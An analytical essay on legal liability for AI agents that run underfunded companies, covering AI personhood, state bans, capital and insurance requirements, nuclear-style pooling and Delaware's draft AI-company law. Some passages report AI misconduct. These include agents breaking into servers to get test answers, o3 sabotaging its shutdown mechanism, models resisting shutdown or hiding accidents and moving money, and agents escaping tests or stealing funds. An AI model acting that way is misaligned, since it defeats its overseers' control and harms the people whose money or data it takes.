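Suppose the AI that manages the example company is as rational as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect, and wants to keep the company's money. Under strict liability, it would still turn down the $400,000 precaution, as a human owner would. Better reasoning would not change that decision, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

The AI might be more careful if it expected large future profits. Suppose it values those profits at $45 million today. Bankruptcy would then cost it $50 million, including the $5 million it already has, which is more than the $40 million needed to make the precaution worthwhile. Victims of an accident could still collect only $5 million, but the precaution would make an accident half as likely.

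This works only if the AI expects to keep the profits. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a human owner might take everything out as dividends and wind up the company. They suggest that owners could pay successful AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. An owner might do this to keep a profitable AI working well, but the owner would still decide how much the AI had to lose.

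For a lawsuit to deter an AI, the AI also has to exist long enough to lose what is at stake. Many agents run for only a few minutes and finish before anyone notices the harm. A lawsuit would influence them only through a longer-lived manager that controlled what they did. Even a long-lived AI might not mind losing one company if fifty others were pursuing the same goal with copies of the same software, since it might not care which of them succeeded.

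Some AIs may not care about money. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were after the answers to a test. The threat of damages could have stopped them only if they had known about it and had needed the money to get the answers. There is some evidence that models act to keep themselves running. *How to Count AIs* cites a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models resisted shutdown more when the researchers told them that they would never run again. An AI like this might also protect the money that pays for its computing power. It could do that by preventing accidents, but also by hiding them or moving the money.

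Deterrence is weakest when an AI can gain more from a wrong than it can lose. If the example company's agent could steal $100 million and keep it out of the courts' reach, it would be risking only $5 million. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib hope that AIs with a steady lawful income will have less reason to turn against the legal system, and may help to stop any that do. This is plausible for an AI that wants to trade for decades, but not for one that could get everything it wanted from a single theft.

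### Rights for AIs, or only duties

In separate work, Salib and Goldstein argue that advanced AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They model humanity and an AI with different goals as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. If the AI owns nothing and humans can switch it off at any time, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. Economic rights would let them trade repeatedly, so attacking would lose each side the gains from future trade.

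These rights would also give an AI assets that a court could seize, though perhaps not many. An AI that started with nothing and saved $4 million a year would need 25 years to cover a $100 million accident, and it could spend the money before then. The argument also depends on AIs being powerful enough to threaten humanity, but an AI agent can empty bank accounts long before AIs are that powerful.

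Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to, and they want the law to treat these agents as "legal actors" with duties but no rights. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, sees this as one sign that agents need legal arrangements beyond ordinary liability. An agent with no property could not pay damages if it breached its duties, but those duties could help victims sue somebody else. For example, a fraud claim can fail when no human knew of the deception. A legislature could close that gap by giving the agent a duty not to deceive and making the deployer liable for any breach, as an employer is for an employee's. This would help victims a lot if the deployer were rich, but it would only add to the example company's unpayable debt.

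*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that some arguments for AI personhood draw on the history of slavery. Roman law had an arrangement between full rights and none, in which an enslaved person could not own property but could trade with a fund that the slaveholder set aside. People who dealt with that person could usually claim only up to the value of the fund, but a slaveholder who had authorized the deal owed the whole debt. An AI company's owner could have similarly limited liability, unless the owner had ordered or approved what the AI agent did. Lawmakers would have to decide whether setting a broad goal, such as making money, counted as approval.

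Brensing quotes Hadfield and Koh's condition that AI agents must have assets "capable of being seized by a court" to be made legal persons. Brensing would meet this condition by placing each AI in an operating company under a holding company that humans control. He is preparing a trial with limited companies in the European Union. The holding company is supposed to provide "ultimate human liability", but if it is itself a limited company, limited liability protects the humans who own it.

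### State laws against AI personhood

Some US states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI. The law also covers land, plants and bodies of water.

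Liability does not seem to have been these states' main concern. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* drew on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, and found that lawmakers used genetics to decide what could be a person. They took the idea from earlier laws that declared embryos to be persons. Laws against AI personhood do not stop software from running a memberless LLC, because the company is the legal person.

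Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood and declare that "any attempt to hold an AI system liable is void". It would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies, and leave humans and companies responsible for the harm these systems cause. The bill went to the House Committee on Technology and Innovation, and will lapse if it does not pass before the legislative session ends at the close of 2026. Legislators in Missouri and Oklahoma have introduced bills with a similar aim.

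*Open Letter to Ohio House Reps* objects that the bill would make some agents impossible to sue, such as one that keeps running after its deployer has died, or one whose deployer is unknown. The agent might control enough Bitcoin to pay its victims, and might admit fault and offer to pay, but a court could not order it to pay. One commenter replied that this was no different from a computer virus written by an anonymous hacker, and that an agent guarding Bitcoin no more owns it than a lake owns a suitcase of money left in it. The letter's author answered that the agent, unlike a lake, can decide to send the money to someone.

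In most cases, victims have a legal claim even if the AI agent is not a legal person. The humans behind the agent remain liable for their own wrongs, and if one of them has died, victims can claim against the estate. Victims also have a claim to any stolen money the agent is holding. The US government already brings forfeiture cases against property itself, such as *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*.

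But the letter does identify a gap. An agent whose deployer has disappeared might hold money that it earned honestly, and private victims have no general right to sue property as the government does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls such an AI an "orphan" and cites it as a reason to give autonomous AIs some default legal status. A narrower rule would be enough. Admiralty law lets people injured by a ship sue the ship, and a court can seize and sell it even if its owner is out of reach. A state could similarly let victims claim against money that an agent controls, without making the agent a person. Ohio's bill might obstruct even that, because it would void every attempt to hold an AI liable.

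### Added to human liability, or in place of it

Ships also show why the owner's liability matters. Victims can usually sue the ship in addition to its owner. But an 1851 US statute lets an owner who neither took part in the fault nor knew of it limit its liability to the ship's value after the accident plus the money owed for the voyage. After the *Titanic* sank, its owner asked a US court to limit claims of about $16 million to roughly $92,000, the value of the lifeboats and the fares. It eventually settled for $664,000.

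A lawmaker has the same choice with AI. Suppose an AI with $5 million in its own name causes the $100 million harm, and its developer can afford to pay the full amount. If the AI were not a person, the $5 million would belong to someone who was not at fault. The table shows what victims would collect, assuming that a developer at fault owes the whole award.

| Rule | Victims prove the developer was at fault | Victims cannot prove it |
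|---|---|---|
| The AI is not a person | $100 million | Nothing |
| The AI is liable as well as the developer | $100 million | $5 million |
| The AI is liable instead of the developer | $5 million | $5 million |

Suppose an AI with $5 million of its own causes $100 million in harm. If the AI's liability is added to the developer's, victims gain up to $5 million and lose nothing. If it replaces the developer's liability, victims are better off on average than with no AI personhood only if their chance of proving the developer's fault was below 5 percent. That threshold is the share of the harm the AI can pay for, so it would rise to 50 percent if the AI had $50 million. Victims with a weak case against the developer might therefore prefer to sue a well-funded AI. But a developer that no longer had to pay damages would have less reason to make the AI safe.

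*How to Count AIs* would let the law hold AI agents liable "either in addition to or instead of their principals". People who carelessly create a dangerous AI could not use the A-corp as a defense, so the A-corp would be an additional defendant. The A-corp would also limit any liability the owner has merely from running the business.

Making an AI a legal person would add a defendant, but it could also reduce what victims collect where each defendant owes only its own share of the damages. Suppose a jury puts 60 percent of the blame for the $100 million harm on the developer and 40 percent on the example company. The victims collect $60 million from the developer and the company's $5 million. Now suppose the AI is a person, it holds the $5 million instead of the company, and the jury gives it half the blame. The developer's share falls to 30 percent, and the victims collect $35 million instead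 of $65 million. In a state where a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault may owe the whole award, they could have collected all $100 million from the developer before the change. To prevent this, the statute would have to provide that blaming the AI does not reduce anyone else's share.

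## Requiring capital, insurance or a richer party to pay

Even if a statute preserves every defendant's share of the blame, victims can go unpaid if none of the defendants has enough money. To prevent that, lawmakers have to ensure before an accident that somebody will be able to pay. The law could require the company to hold more capital, post a bond or buy insurance. It could also make the company's owner, its lender or the developer of its AI model liable for whatever the company cannot pay, or have the government cover that amount.

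The table compares some of these rules for the example company's $100 million accident, assuming strict liability. As before, the precaution costs $400,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent.

| Rule | Who bears the $100 million | Does the company take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Company $5 million, victims $95 million | No |
| Minimum capital of just over $40 million | Company $40 million, victims $60 million | Yes |
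| $10 million of insurance | Company $5 million, insurer $10 million, victims $85 million | No |
| $100 million of insurance, insurer can check the precaution | Insurer | Yes |
| $100 million of insurance, insurer cannot check it | Insurer | No |
| Owner with another $200 million is liable | Company $5 million, owner $95 million | Yes |
| Developer is liable for the shortfall | Company $5 million, developer $95 million | Only if the developer insists |
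| Government pays the shortfall | Company $5 million, taxpayers $95 million | No |

### Minimum capital and bonds

The precaution saves the company money only if the company has more than $40 million to lose. If the law sets the minimum capital slightly above that and the owner puts in another $35 million, expected annual harm falls from $2 million to $1 million, and the part expected to go unpaid falls from $1.9 million to about $600,000.

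A minimum this high can also close a business that is worth keeping. Suppose the business earns $1.5 million a year before safety and accident costs. The precaution costs $400,000 a year and leaves $1 million in expected harm, so with the precaution the business is worth $100,000 a year to society. But if the owner could earn three percentage points more by investing elsewhere, tying up $35 million costs another $1.05 million a year. After paying for the precaution and an expected $400,000 in damages, the owner would lose about $350,000 a year and would shut the business down.

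Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the best minimum asset requirement is lower than the full harm an accident could cause. A business with almost enough money to pay for an accident already has nearly the right incentives, so letting it operate does little damage and may do some good. People's assets are fixed in the model, so a minimum doesn't make anyone more careful and only keeps out the poorest, who would have taken the least care. Shavell thinks a higher minimum is justified for companies because they can raise money.

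In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh assume that care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability, as a spending limit on an AI agent would. They find that the best policy can then be to ban judgment-proof people from the activity.

A company can lose its capital or pay it out before an accident. A bond is more secure because an outside firm promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the company does not. The outside firm can then demand the money back from the company, so the firm has a reason to choose its customers carefully.

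### When compulsory insurance helps, and when it does harm

Insurance ties up much less money than capital. Full cover for the example company would cost $2 million a year without the precaution and $1 million with it, ignoring the insurer's expenses. If the insurer can check what the company does and price the policy accordingly, the company will spend $400,000 on the precaution to save $1 million in premiums. The owner of the agent that earns $1.5 million keeps $100,000 after paying for both the premium and the precaution, which is what the business is worth to society. An agent that earns only $1 million cannot cover these costs, so its owner will close it.

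A low coverage limit removes most of this benefit. If the company had to carry $10 million of cover, its premium would be $200,000 a year without the precaution and $100,000 with it. The precaution would also reduce the expected loss of the company's own $5 million by $50,000. The total saving of $150,000 is far less than the precaution's $400,000 cost. The company would take the precaution only if the required cover were above $35 million.

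Shavell finds that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best capital requirement. When they cannot, compulsory insurance may make accidents more likely. A company with $50 million of its own would voluntarily spend $400,000 on the precaution, because it saves an expected $500,000 a year. If the law makes the company buy $100 million of cover from an insurer that cannot tell whether it is careful, it no longer has a reason to spend the $400,000, because the insurer will pay for everything. Victims are compensated, but the chance of an accident doubles.

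Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care even for someone who would lose everything with or without it, because paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. In Shavell's example, a person with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 at stake. There is some evidence that insurance weakens drivers' incentives. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied US states from 1970 to 1998, as many made car insurance compulsory, and concluded in 2004 that more insurance had led to more traffic deaths.

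Shavell also thinks these requirements tend to do harm when a company's victims are its own customers, because the fear of losing business already makes the company careful. That reasoning applies only if customers know the risk, and it does not cover victims who are not customers.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on such a requirement comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it to prevent leaks. A small operator could instead go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond or similar security. Boomhower (2019) studied the law's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

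The rule took effect for each operator at its annual license renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when the rule applied to them. Boomhower could therefore compare operators that already needed a bond in a given month with those that did not yet need one. Most of the operators were small, and four-fifths had revenue below about $1.05 million a year.

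Boomhower's *Online Appendix* reports that 28 percent of the smallest fifth of operators quit the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with about 17 percent the year before. About 7 percent of the largest fifth quit in each year. The smaller operators that remained cut their output by about 5 percent, and much of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

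After Texas began requiring all oil and gas operators to post bonds, those leaving the industry abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by almost a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69 percent relative to the amount of drilling, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout records cover whole states, so we cannot tell from them which operators became safer.

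According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), premiums depended on an operator's finances and safety record, and the operators with the worst records left. The improvement therefore came partly from better practices and partly from driving out dangerous businesses. This is good evidence that requiring small companies to find an insurer or guarantor can prevent harm. It is weaker evidence about AI, because insurers already knew a lot about oil wells, including roughly what it costs to plug one.

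Small operators complained about the price of bonds. The Texas House Research Organization reports that supporters of a 2003 bill argued that many small operators could not find bonds at a reasonable price, especially after the September 11 attacks. The bill would have let operators with a good record pay a lower annual fee. The complaint had some basis, since arranging a bond can cost more than the expected cleanup.

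Legislatures have often responded to such complaints by keeping the amounts low. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states the required bond did not cover the actual cost of plugging the average abandoned well. Low bonds encourage companies to pass old wells to poorer ones. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after changing hands, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had not changed hands. Wells acquired by small firms were the least likely to have been plugged.

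Some of these sales made sense because small firms can run old wells more cheaply. An AI developer could also have an ordinary reason to sell an aging agent to a small company. If the law based the required cover on the company's size rather than on what the agent could do, the sale would reduce the money available to victims without making the agent any safer.

### Making owners, lenders or developers liable

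Under Hansmann and Kraakman's pro rata rule, the example company's sole owner would owe the whole $95 million shortfall. With $205 million at stake, including the company's own assets, the owner would take the precaution. Regulators would not have to work out the right amount of capital or insurance.

The rule works less well when ownership is spread out. If twenty people each own 5 percent and three of them have no money, victims are left $14.25 million short, because the other seventeen owe only their own shares. An owner could also hold the shares through a second company with no other assets, so the law would have to hold the person behind that company liable. The rule cannot apply to a memberless company, because it has no shareholders.

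In 2020, John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller, law professors at Oxford, wrote about "self-driving corporations", companies run by software without human directors. They expected the first ones to be subsidiaries with a narrow task, such as owning and operating a single robot taxi. They saw a good case for making shareholders liable to accident victims, but thought chains of foreign companies would make the shareholders hard to find.

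Liability could also fall on a lender. Shavell points out that a liable lender will insist on precautions if it can see how careful the borrower is. If it cannot, it will charge more interest, which leaves the borrower with less to lose, so it may be best to make lenders liable for only part of the harm. Lenders also resist such liability, and in 1996 Congress limited their liability for cleaning up borrowers' polluted land, after courts had suggested that a bank with influence over a borrower's waste disposal might have to pay.

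The developer of the AI model may be better placed than a bank to supervise the company. If the law made the developer pay the missing $95 million regardless of fault, its expected cost would be $1.9 million a year if the company skipped the precaution and $950,000 if the company took it. The developer would gain by making the $400,000 precaution a condition of using the model, provided it could check compliance. A developer that publishes downloadable weights can't check compliance, so the same rule would mostly discourage it from publishing.

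Armour and Eidenmüller reject liability for suppliers because the company that uses the AI can prevent failures at the lowest cost. They assumed that companies would design and specify their own algorithms, and on that assumption their argument was reasonable. But someone who rents an agent today may control little beyond its instructions and its access to money. If developers were liable, though, they might refuse to serve small companies without proof of insurance.

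### How nuclear power companies share the cost

People who want government support for AI insurance usually begin with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the US. When private companies were considering building reactors, nobody knew how likely a disaster was, and insurers would not cover the worst case. The act limited the companies' liability and in return ensured that some money would be available to compensate victims.

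The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current rules for nuclear accident liability. The owner of each large plant must buy the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. These contributions would raise another $15 billion, bringing the total to $15.5 billion. A 5 percent surcharge could increase it to about $16.3 billion.

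The industry owes nothing above this total. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. Victims might also wait a long time for what the industry does owe. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims avoid a long dispute about fault. The system did well in its one serious test, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was well within the $140 million of private insurance then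 available, so the industry has never had to keep its promise to pay claims beyond what that insurance covers.

Critics call the US cap on nuclear liability a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the US cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Like a cap on a robot maker's liability, it protects owners who could afford to pay more.

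The shared layer would be the most useful part to copy. Suppose six large AI developers each promised to pay up to $10 billion toward the damages from an accident at any of them. Victims of a $20 billion accident could collect in full, and each developer would have a reason to object if another was careless. But the combined $60 billion would cover only 12% of the damages from a $500 billion disaster.

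A pool of 95 similar companies could also cover the $95 million missing after the example company's accident, with about $1 million from each. But each company's promise to pay would be worth only what the company still owned when payment was due. If they all ran the same faulty agent, they might all have their own victims to compensate.

### Proposals for AI

Armour and Eidenmüller would make a self-driving corporation strictly liable for the harm its software causes and require it to carry insurance. The minimum cover would depend on its line of business, and the registrar would refuse to register it without proof of cover. They also want its founders to declare that the software's goals fall within limits set by law. They reject a very high capital requirement because it would keep out new businesses and the capital might be used up by the time anyone needed it.

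A registration check is simple to administer, but a policy can lapse the next year or exclude the kind of accident that happens. The law would have to require the insurer to report a cancellation and to pay victims even if the company had broken the policy's conditions. Many countries have such rules for car insurance.

Pearson considers AI agents with no traceable owner. Such an agent might have to show proof of insurance before it could buy the computing power it needs. If it had to deposit capital before registering, it would first have to earn or borrow the money, so it might already have been operating outside the system. It could also pay a person to open accounts on its behalf. Insurance requires less money at the start, but premiums track risk only if the agent cannot escape its record by taking a new identity. Pearson presents capital requirements as a thought experiment and expects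 them to work mainly on agents that already intend to obey the law.

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that lawmakers should assign liability clearly and require AI developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to study the dangers and promote safer designs, and their work would help regulators write better rules. Trout does not think insurers could replace regulators, and would have the government handle the largest risks.

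*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, explains how the government might insure those risks. Developers would have to join a public scheme and pay a fee based on how dangerous their systems were. The government would estimate the danger by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. If the experts thought a system had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $100 million a year, and halving the risk would save the developer $50 million a year.

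The developer would pay before anything went wrong, so the incentive would not depend on whether it could survive the disaster. For the same reason, the fee would be useful even if no government could really compensate the victims. But if the experts' estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the fee would be too, and there might never be enough accidents to correct the estimate.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* would follow the nuclear model more closely. Private companies would cover the first layers of losses from an AI catastrophe, and the government would cover the rest in return for contributions, security requirements or disclosure. If the government promised this in advance, insurers would not suddenly withdraw cover after a bad year. Such a promise would go further than Price-Anderson does for large reactors, since Congress has promised only to consider paying more. *Unbounded Harms,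 Bounded Law* (2026) agrees that only governments can reliably pay in full once claims exceed private capacity, but warns that the nuclear arrangements are a limited model for AI, since an agent may lack the license and fixed site that a reactor has.

### Punishing near misses

Ordinary damages do little to discourage harm too large for a developer to pay for. In Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, therefore proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that have not happened. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been part of something much larger.

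Suppose a system has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe that nobody could pay for. The expected harm is $10 million a year. The system also has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a related accident that injures one person. To make the developer bear that $10 million a year, a court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages after each small accident.

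The award would be far larger than the injury. US courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has said the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's loss. Weil's version would therefore probably need a statute and might still fail in court. The example company could not pay $1 billion either. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose combining punitive damages with strict liability and an insurance requirement that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. But several large states do not allow insurance against punitive damages, so the law would have to permit such coverage.

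Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this objection and replies that the size of the award should depend heavily on whether preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the larger risk. A judge would find this very hard to estimate. If an agent escapes from a test and steals some files, better file security might prevent the next theft but leave the agent just as inclined to escape.

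### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business policies have become less reliable for covering harm from AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover. The example company might therefore satisfy a rule that required only "liability insurance" with a policy that paid its victims nothing.

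Specialist firms sell separate cover. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability policies with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, has offered up to $50 million for losses caused by AI agents. If the example company had a $50 million policy, its victims could collect $55 million. That much cover would also make the precaution worthwhile if the insurer gave the company a full discount for taking it.

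The largest developers need much more. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025, though another account put the figure far lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were then considering setting aside investors' money for claims. Such self-insurance makes sense for a rich company facing ordinary lawsuits, but it adds nothing to what victims can collect in a disaster unless the company puts the money where its other creditors cannot take it.

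No known general law requires AI developers, or companies that run agents, to buy liability insurance, but California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent security. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but it would have capped liability for death and injury at €2 million per incident. The European Commission left both out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022. Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies would require a minimum amount of capital.

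### Can insurers price AI, and will they make it safer?

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, and AI agents have a short record. The Casualty Actuarial Society adds that agents behave unpredictably. If an insurer can only estimate the example company's risk at between 0.5 and 5 percent a year, a fair premium for full cover could be anything from $500,000 to $5 million. A new version of the underlying model might make last year's figures useless.

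Insurers covered nuclear plants in 1957 despite missing data, and a law can start with modest limits and raise them as records accumulate. Lawmakers could speed this up by making companies report accidents and near misses. In the meantime, though, insurers will charge extra for their uncertainty, and some worthwhile businesses will not be able to afford it.

Compulsory insurance would burden small companies most. Shavell argues that a business can borrow against its future profits to pay the premium, so the requirement should stop only businesses that do more harm than good. But banks may refuse to lend to a new company with no customers. It would help if insurers charged less to cover agents that cannot move money or run code, since those agents can do less harm. Exempting small companies altogether would bring back the judgment-proof problem.

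Many companies run the same few models, so many of them may have accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in premiums to cover 1,000 companies for $100 million each, and each company has a 1 percent chance of an accident each year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will very rarely see more than twenty. If they all come from a single fault in a shared model, it will pay nothing in most years and then owe $100 billion at once. The average loss is the same, but the insurer would be judgment-proof too. Government backing is easier to defend for this kind of loss than for unrelated accidents, which private insurers can handle.

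An insurer can also make money without making anyone safer. If it charges every company that runs agents an average rate of $1.5 million, the example company saves nothing by taking the precaution. To set rates by risk, the insurer would have to pay to inspect each customer, and a competitor could copy what it learned. However, the precaution is worth $1 million a year to the insurer, which would not have to pass on all of this. The company will take the precaution for an annual discount of a little more than $400,000.

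## Testing Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies

Delaware is considering a law that would protect the owner of an AI-run company from its debts if the owner keeps the company funded. The draft, dated June 2, 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which has a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. The example company could become an AIC, so its $100 million accident is a useful test of the draft.

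The draft is written as a bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), but no legislator had introduced it by November 19 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that the bill is likely to be introduced in 2027. Because it would impose a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber to pass.

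The project began in 2025, when the legislature passed a joint resolution in favor of testing AI under relaxed rules. The state's Artificial Intelligence Commission then formed a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan to write a legal framework, and Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez set up a group to work out how a trial might operate (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the principal drafter.

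The state's partner was Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the plan in a July op-ed. John Nay, who founded Norm Ai, also co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article that treated memberless LLCs as a real possibility. The Delaware draft is more cautious because it requires every AIC to have an owner.

### One owner and an AI manager

The owner, called the member, can be a person or a Delaware company, but not another AIC. The agent runs the business without routine human supervision and must keep a signed record of every action it takes. An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. A reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He agreed that it could but doubted that any company would do it.

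At first, AICs could exist only in a supervised trial lasting 30 months. Applicants would have to be Delaware companies and finish their tests within 24 months. A committee chaired by the secretary of state would choose the participants and could exempt them from state licensing rules and other regulations, if the agency in charge of each rule agreed. The chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or a designee, would sit on the committee, although that court might later have to interpret the liability clauses. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

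An AIC would be easier for claimants to find and sue than a memberless LLC. Its public certificate of formation must name the member, which an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate does not have to do. The member also consents to lawsuits in Delaware. If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt, it stops being a member, and under section 81-601 an AIC without a member must dissolve.

The draft also presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can work out, and that it intended the foreseeable results of its acts. So a fraud claim against an AIC would not fail merely because no human knew about the deception. But these presumptions do not apply to the member, which is more likely than the AIC to have money.

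### Does the example company have enough capital?

Section 81-102 sets five conditions for an AIC to be "adequately capitalized". The AIC must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for what it does, and pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount that the secretary of state sets. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or very safe short-term securities.

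The liabilities include contingent ones, meaning debts the company will owe only if something happens. Suppose the minimum is $1 million and the example company's agent has its usual 2 percent yearly chance of causing the $100 million harm. That risk counts as a $2 million liability at its expected value. The company needs more than $3 million, so it passes with $5 million if at least $1 million of that is in cash.

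But the draft doesn't explain how to value a contingent liability. Accountants would normally record nothing for an accident that has not happened, in which case $1.1 million would be enough. If the company had to count the full $100 million, it would need more than $101 million, and hardly any small business could pass. In bankruptcy cases, US courts often discount contingent debts by their probability, which supports the $2 million figure. But over a two-year trial the expected harm is $4 million, and the company would narrowly fail, because $5 million does not exceed $4 million plus $1 million.

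The company must also have "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged". This requirement would reopen the veil-piercing dispute over whether to judge capital against the expected harm or the actual harm.

The draft also leaves open the amount of the minimum. The secretary of state could set it at $10,000 or $50 million, and the draft does not require a higher minimum for more dangerous agents. A minimum of $1 million would not be enough to make the example company buy the $400,000 precaution.

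### How the shield works

Suppose the investor who owns the example company keeps the other $200 million in a Delaware holding company, which becomes the AIC's member.

Section 81-303 gives an AIC's member more protection than the usual limited liability of an LLC's member. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when the act took place, the member is not liable merely because the AIC was the member's instrument, as in a veil-piercing case, or acted as the member's agent.

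Under Delaware's draft law, a member who undercapitalizes an AIC loses the draft's extra protection, but the usual rule still applies, so victims would still have to prove that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* summarizes the sponsors' plan as taking away such a member's limited liability, which the draft's text does not clearly do.

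The member of a well-funded AIC is still liable in two cases. The first is if the member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" to include violations by someone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The second case is if the member allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

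The exception for business outside the stated purpose could help victims considerably. Emptying strangers' bank accounts is outside the purpose of a company registered to pay suppliers' invoices. If the holding company received complaints and ignored them, it could be liable for all the resulting harm. It might try to avoid this by stating a very broad purpose, but the draft requires a "reasonably detailed" description, and the purpose must be lawful. The exception would not help victims if the holding company had no reason to suspect anything.

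Under section 81-302, the member also remains liable for its own conduct, as it would with an ordinary LLC. Victims might find this liability easier to prove under the trial program, because applicants must describe the risks to outsiders in advance, swear that they can shut the agent down, and report adverse events promptly. A holding company that reported an adverse event but left the agent running would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the danger or couldn't stop it.

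### After the accident

Suppose the agent has emptied the accounts and the AIC owes its victims $100 million. The holding company committed no fraud and had no reason to suspect the agent. The draft can be read either to require the holding company to pay the $95 million that the AIC cannot, or to protect it from having to pay.

The holding company would rely on section 81-303. The AIC had enough capital when its agent acted, and no exception applies. The section also provides that a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is a member. On this reading, victims collect $5 million and $95 million remains unpaid.

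The victims would rely on section 81-402, which requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Once the AIC owes $100 million, it needs more than $101 million in assets. It has $5 million, so the holding company must add just over $96 million. Section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. The victims are creditors, so on this reading they can collect everything they are owed.

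The missing capital might be smaller if victims sued for it before winning damages. If they had a 60 percent chance of winning, a court might count their claim as a $60 million liability, and the amount would be about $56 million.

The holding company's best argument is that the victims' reading would remove almost all of the liability shield's protection. Under that reading, any debt an AIC cannot pay leaves it undercapitalized, so its member would always have to pay. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. The word "keep" also suggests adding capital to a working business rather than rescuing a ruined one.

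The victims can reply that the duty to contribute has no stated limit, and that creditors need it mainly when the company can't pay them. They can also argue that the holding company would owe the money because it accepted a separate duty, not solely because it was a member. The victims have the better argument on the wording, but a Delaware judge might be reluctant to read a law meant to shield owners as making them liable without limit. No court has interpreted this text, and the legislature could settle the question with one sentence.

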